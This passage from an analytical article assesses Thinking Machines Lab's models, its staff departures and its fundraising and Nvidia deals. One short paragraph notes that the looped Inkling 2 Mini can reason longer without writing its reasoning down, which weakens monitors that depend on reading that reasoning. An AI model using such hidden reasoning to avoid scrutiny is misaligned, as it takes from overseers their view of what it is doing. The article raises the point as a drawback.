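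*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time, by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. It uses the Progress Index, a separate scale from Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka gives no figure for any Inkling model, but if Ergo leads the American open models, Inkling 2 Small can score no higher and must also be at least 177 days behind.

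For a while, Inkling 2 Small led a narrower category, open-weight models from outside China. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring model in that group once the lab released the weights. Amazon released Ergo about three weeks later, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) ran both models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and got 74.2 per cent for Ergo and 67.3 for Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines Lab's own run had produced 72.1, which would make the gap much smaller. Ergo had a larger lead on AutomationBench-AA, 70.0 to 45.6, for which Amazon used an independent leaderboard. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported a lead of only four points on another ranking of agent tasks, and found Inkling 2 Small stronger in general chat. Ergo also has nearly twice as many parameters.

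By December 2026, the lab was among the best American developers of open-weight models but not a frontier lab in overall capability. The name "Small" suggests a larger second-generation model may follow, but the lab has not released one.

### Whether the research is at the frontier

The lab's research gives it a better claim to be a frontier lab than its scores do. Raschka picked out two features of Inkling's design that few other models share. The first is that every layer includes short convolutions, which blend each token's data with that of its neighbours. The second is that Inkling keeps track of word order by learning how much the distance between two tokens should matter, whereas many current models rotate the numbers that represent a token according to its position. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, which makes competing open models, called Inkling "pretty good" and its design choices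 interesting, in remarks that IBM published.

Inkling 2 Mini is a bolder experiment. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and each token passes through the two middle blocks three times:

6 + (3 × 6) + (3 × 6) + 6 = 48 passes

The model thus performs the computation of 48 layers but stores only 24, which helps it fit on a laptop. The lab also trained a version without loops, which, according to Constantin, cost 7.5 per cent less to train but needed 140 per cent more computing at run time to perform as well.

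Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the model scored 20 in independent tests, level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, using roughly a third of the computation. The model is efficient for its size, but OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 28 and cost $0.15 per task, compared with $0.59 for Inkling 2 Mini.

One drawback, which the lab itself pointed out, is that looping lets a model reason for longer without writing the reasoning down. People who monitor AI systems for bad behaviour often depend on reading written reasoning.

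Researchers had tried looped models for years before this one, but a downloadable model with measured benefits and drawbacks is still a contribution. Other labs can build on it, as they can on the lab's earlier work on repeatable answers. In 2026 the lab also previewed what it calls interaction models, which fit its original promise to stress collaboration between people and AI. The preview shows where the research is going, but it is weak evidence of capability. It is reasonable to place the lab's research at the frontier in a few specialised areas, though investors usually mean more than that when they call a company a frontier lab.

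### Deliveries and customers

The lab has mostly delivered what it promised, roughly on schedule, so doubts about whether it would release anything have held up less well than doubts about whether it is a frontier lab.

| Promise | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A first product | "In the next couple months" from 15 July 2025 | Tinker, 1 October 2025 |
| The lab's "best science" | Soon after 15 July 2025 | Research blog, from 10 September 2025 |
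| Its own models | 2026 | Inkling, 15 July 2026 |
| Weights of Inkling 2 Small | The week after 5 November 2026 | On time |
| Models "at the frontier of capabilities" | No date | Not yet, on overall capability |

Tinker's delays were minor. It launched 78 days after Murati's post, a little over a couple of months, and access was limited until December.

It is harder to tell how many people use the results. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reportedly uses Inkling-Small, which would be a good reference from a demanding customer. Five companies were offering to run Inkling 2 Small for customers within days of the release of its weights, according to *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex. But a host can list a model before there is any demand for it, and can easily drop it later. *Inkling-NVFP4*, from the hosting company Doubleword,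 records that the company retired the original Inkling on 30 October, three and a half months after the model's launch. Doubleword recommended replacing it with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Inkling had beaten by three points on the Intelligence Index in July.

The lab has not published revenue figures for Tinker or the models. Even heavy use of Inkling would not guarantee much income, because the licence lets other companies sell access to the models without paying the lab. Prime Intellect, one of the five hosts, was charging half the lab's price for Inkling 2 Small in mid-November.

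## How did the departures and later fundraising change the criticism?

Investors had paid mostly for the lab's researchers, so critics had something new to criticize when some of them began to leave. In July 2025 the valuation, excluding the cash, was about $222 million for each of 45 hires. A carmaker that loses its best engineers still owns its factories and designs, but Thinking Machines Lab had no product or customers when Meta first approached its staff, who were free to leave.

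Ordinary start-up contracts limit the damage from departures. Founders and employees usually earn their shares over several years, and a company can take back the unearned shares of anyone who leaves and offer them to a replacement. But the person still takes their knowledge of how to train large models to a rival.

Investors may also suspect that the work is going badly when a co-founder leaves, because he has seen the unreleased model and they cannot easily judge it themselves. That inference is weaker when a rival such as Meta makes a huge offer, because a researcher might accept it while still thinking highly of the lab.

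### Three co-founders in four months

Co-founder Andrew Tulloch, one of the researchers who turned Meta down in the summer of 2025, left for Meta that October.

The larger loss came on Wednesday 14 January 2026, when Murati dismissed Barret Zoph, the lab's chief technology officer and a co-founder. The same day Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI, along with Luke Metz, another co-founder of the lab, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its wider founding team. By the next day at least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reportedly leaving (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that five people left that week, four of whom joined OpenAI.

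Published accounts of why Murati dismissed Zoph differ. The technology publication Core Memory reported that she told staff it was for "unethical conduct". The Information cited one anonymous person, who said Murati told a staff meeting that the reasons were poor performance and speaking with competitors. During the same meeting, Metz and Schoenholz announced in separate Slack messages that they were quitting. Contrary Research reports that Murati was unhappy with Zoph's recent productivity, and that the three men had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

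Simo gave OpenAI's version in a staff memo reported by Bloomberg. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She added that OpenAI did "not share these concerns" about the alleged "unethical reasons". She also said publicly that OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks. Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did not respond to Kahn and Goldman on the record.

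The criticism of the lab applies under either account. If Murati removed an executive who was performing badly, investors had misjudged one of the people they were paying for. If OpenAI lured him away, their investment was vulnerable to competitors hiring the lab's staff.

Business Insider counted about 13 departures from the founding team by May 2026, including three of the six co-founders. That was about a third of the founding team, which implies a team of roughly 40. The lab had meanwhile grown to more than 150 staff, and some later coverage confused the founding team with the whole company. Nikita Statsenko wrote in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a November 2026 article on a Russian business site, that a third of the whole team had left, but 13 people would be less than a tenth of a staff of 150.

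### The $50 billion round that stalled

The January exits came while the lab was trying to raise more money. On 13 November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the lab was in early talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, and some of its sources thought it could reach $55 billion or $60 billion (cited in Reuters, *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks*, 2025). The Information reported that the lab wanted up to $5 billion for research, hiring and computing (cited in The Decoder, *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*). The lab was also working on a consumer product.

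Murati was therefore asking for about four times the July valuation four months later. In between, the lab had started its research blog and released Tinker, which was six weeks old and still had restricted access. The Information commented that the lab had "yet to prove why it deserves an expensive valuation". Critics had already said much the same about the $12 billion valuation, and justifying $50 billion required considerably more evidence.

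The talks at a $50 billion valuation eventually broke off. The departures may have been the reason. The timing fits, Kahn and Goldman noted that venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave, and The Decoder wrote in January that the round might be in jeopardy. But investors could also have refused the price for other reasons, and none of them has publicly explained why the talks failed.

In May 2026, two months before Inkling's release, the news site Puck criticised the lab's output. The lab had by then released Tinker and published research, but had not released a model of its own.

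### The replies

Kahn and Goldman's explanation was that neolabs in general cannot match the pay at larger companies. Google and Meta can offer researchers cash and listed shares, which the researchers can sometimes sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic had both discussed going public within a year or two. Shares in a younger lab might one day be worth billions, but their owners would probably have to wait longer to sell them and run a greater risk of getting nothing.

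A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the exits had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage the lab's fundraising. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but the arithmetic supports the point about pay. Several of Meta's offers in 2025 reportedly exceeded $200 million, and matching ten offers of that size in cash would have used up the entire seed round:

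10 × $200 million = $2 billion

Safe Superintelligence also lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta, which suggests that Murati's management was not the only reason for such departures.

The higher pay on offer elsewhere is a fair defence of Murati over the departures, but it does little to justify the lab's valuation. If richer companies can outbid the lab for its researchers whenever they choose, investors should have paid less for the team.

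Money may not have been the only reason either. The same former researcher described frustration inside the lab about its product direction, though this had been "resolved more recently". Kahn and Goldman thought it might be significant that the three men would report to Simo, who ran OpenAI's product work, rather than to its head of research. They also suggested the lab might struggle to get enough chips, because Nvidia prioritizes customers who buy in large volumes.

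The lab could also point to its hires. Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta, replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. Chintala co-created PyTorch, the open-source software that many researchers use to build AI models, and his appointment shows that the lab could still attract well-known engineers. Headcount is weaker evidence, because 100 new employees do not necessarily replace the few people whose reputations helped raise the money.

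Murati spoke more about money than about the loss of people at Bloomberg's conference in June 2026, after Business Insider's count and before Inkling came out. She said the lab needed a lot of capital, which explains why she kept looking for investors but also implies that the first $2 billion would not be enough.

The best reply came the following month, when the lab released Inkling, a large model it had trained from scratch. The lab had lost its chief technology officer six months earlier. The departures did not stop it from finishing the model, though they may have slowed the work or made the model worse, and outsiders have no way to check whether they did.

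### A second attempt at $40 billion

By September 2026 Murati was in talks to raise money again. On 3 September The Information reported that the lab wanted $1 billion or more at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The Information later revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, but Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that many other outlets had already repeated the smaller figure. Accel, which had invested in the seed round, was in talks to lead. Nvidia would supply about half the money, roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

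The detail came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks, according to a post by Amir Efrati of The Information. The firm was well placed to know, but it also owned shares in the lab and so had an interest in a high price.

On 6 November Statsenko wrote that the lab was preparing to raise $5 billion. Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language report of 9 November, cited Business Insider, whose several sources familiar with the talks said that the lab was close to securing that sum at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment and that the round might close soon. Neither article describes a completed round. A Sacra profile updated after the 5 November release of Inkling 2 Small still put the lab's total funding at $2 billion, but this is only weak evidence that the round remained open, because the total does not seem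 to include Nvidia's March investment. Without confirmation from the lab or an investor, $40 billion is a price under negotiation.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion, including the investment | Closed |
| November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | About $50 billion, possibly $60 billion | Talks broke off |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Completed |
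| September 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion, before the investment | In talks |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion, before the investment | Reportedly close |

For the existing shareholders, the useful comparison is between the company's value after the last round and its value before the next one:

$40 billion ÷ $12 billion ≈ 3.3

The seed investors' shares would thus be worth up to 3.3 times what they paid, on paper. The actual multiple would be lower, because any shares the lab has issued since July 2025, including Nvidia's in March, reduce the portion of the company that each earlier share represents. The $12 billion is also only the last public valuation, and Nvidia may have invested at a different one.

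The $5 billion of new money would bring the valuation to $45 billion and give the new investors about 11 per cent of the company. The seed investors got about 17 per cent for $2 billion. If the deal goes through on these terms, Murati will have raised two and a half times as much money as in the seed round for a smaller share.

Yet $40 billion is a fifth less than the $50 billion the lab sought in 2025. The reports do not make clear whether the $50 billion included the new money. If it did, a $5 billion investment would have valued the existing company at $45 billion, and $40 billion is only 11 per cent below that. Either way, the lab would be accepting a lower valuation after releasing its own models than it sought before it had released any. This is awkward for anyone who defended the earlier figure, but it is not a fall in value, since nobody is known to have bought shares at $50 billion.

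### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia's part in the new round led to a newer objection, made by Dina among others, that Nvidia would be paying one of its own customers to buy its chips. Derek Thompson had already listed such deals as a warning sign in 2025, when Nvidia was one of many investors in the seed round. The objection is stronger if Nvidia supplies half the money for the new round.

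Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab had agreed in March 2026 to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting early in 2027. Nvidia also made what Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called a "significant investment" in the lab. The industry measures large computing projects by the power they draw, and Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) noted that only the largest AI labs had approached this scale. It took the agreement as a sign that Murati meant to compete with those labs rather than just build tools for other companies' models.

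Critics call such arrangements circular financing. In a simple case, Nvidia pays the lab $2.5 billion for shares. The lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips, either buying them directly or renting them from a data-centre company that buys them. Nvidia then reports higher sales, and the lab has a higher valuation and more computing power. Both companies look healthier, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything the lab makes. If those customers never come, Nvidia's shares in the lab lose value at the same time as the lab stops ordering chips.

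The sums involved limit how far this can go. On an earnings call in August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. Vera Rubin systems are newer and may cost a different amount, but the estimate gives a sense of the scale:

$5 billion ÷ $60 billion ≈ 8 per cent

$6 billion ÷ $50 billion = 12 per cent

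Even if the lab spent nothing on salaries, the whole round would cover at most about an eighth of the cost of one gigawatt. Nvidia's share of the round, $2.5 billion to $3 billion, would be less than a tenth of the $35 billion it could expect in sales. So most of the money for Nvidia's orders would have to come from someone else.

The lab may not need all the money at once, because it could rent the gigawatt of computing it has committed to use from a company that builds and owns the data centre. If that company recovered $50 billion to $60 billion over five years, the lab would owe $10 billion to $12 billion a year, before electricity and the owner's profit. The new round would cover five to seven months of that. A gradual start would lower the early bills, but the lab would still need large revenues or more investors within a few years.

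There is a reasonable case for the deal. Kahn and Goldman suggested in January that a shortage of computing power might be one reason researchers left, and an agreement with the main supplier of AI chips addresses that shortage. Nvidia would also lose a substantial sum if the lab failed. And its largest customers, such as Microsoft and Meta, buy so many chips that a $3 billion stake is trivial by comparison, so Nvidia has little need to inflate its sales through Thinking Machines Lab.

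Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* suggests that Berkshire Hathaway's $10 billion investment in Google may have been useful mainly as a signal that demand for computing would exceed expectations. A large Nvidia stake could be a similar signal about Murati's lab. As in the seed round, though, Nvidia's investment is less convincing than one from an investor with nothing to sell the lab, because Nvidia also stands to gain chip orders. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia also took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, when that company still had no product. Nvidia's backing is therefore weak evidence of how good the lab's products are.

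Accel's role as lead investor is somewhat reassuring, because the lead investor usually negotiates the price and Accel, unlike Nvidia, does not sell chips. But both firms already own shares in the lab, and a high price would raise the paper value of those shares. A lead investor with no earlier stake would be better evidence that the lab is worth $40 billion.

### From no product to the cost of competing

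In the summer of 2025, the main complaint was that the lab had nothing to sell. Tinker's release in October addressed that, and Inkling addressed the later complaint that the lab only adapted other companies' models. By then critics had shifted their focus, first to whether the lab could keep its staff after the January departures, and then to whether it could compete with larger companies and pay for the computing it needs.

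A product launch cannot settle these newer complaints in the same way. OpenAI or Meta can make the lab's researchers another offer at any time. Inkling 2 Small has already lost its lead among open-weight models from outside China, and a better successor would need even more computing power.

A higher valuation also means the company must become worth more to give new investors the same return. Ignoring dilution from later share sales, the seed investors need the company to be worth $120 billion to make ten times their money. Investors who bought in at $45 billion would need it to be worth $450 billion, more than Anthropic's valuation when it raised money in early 2026.
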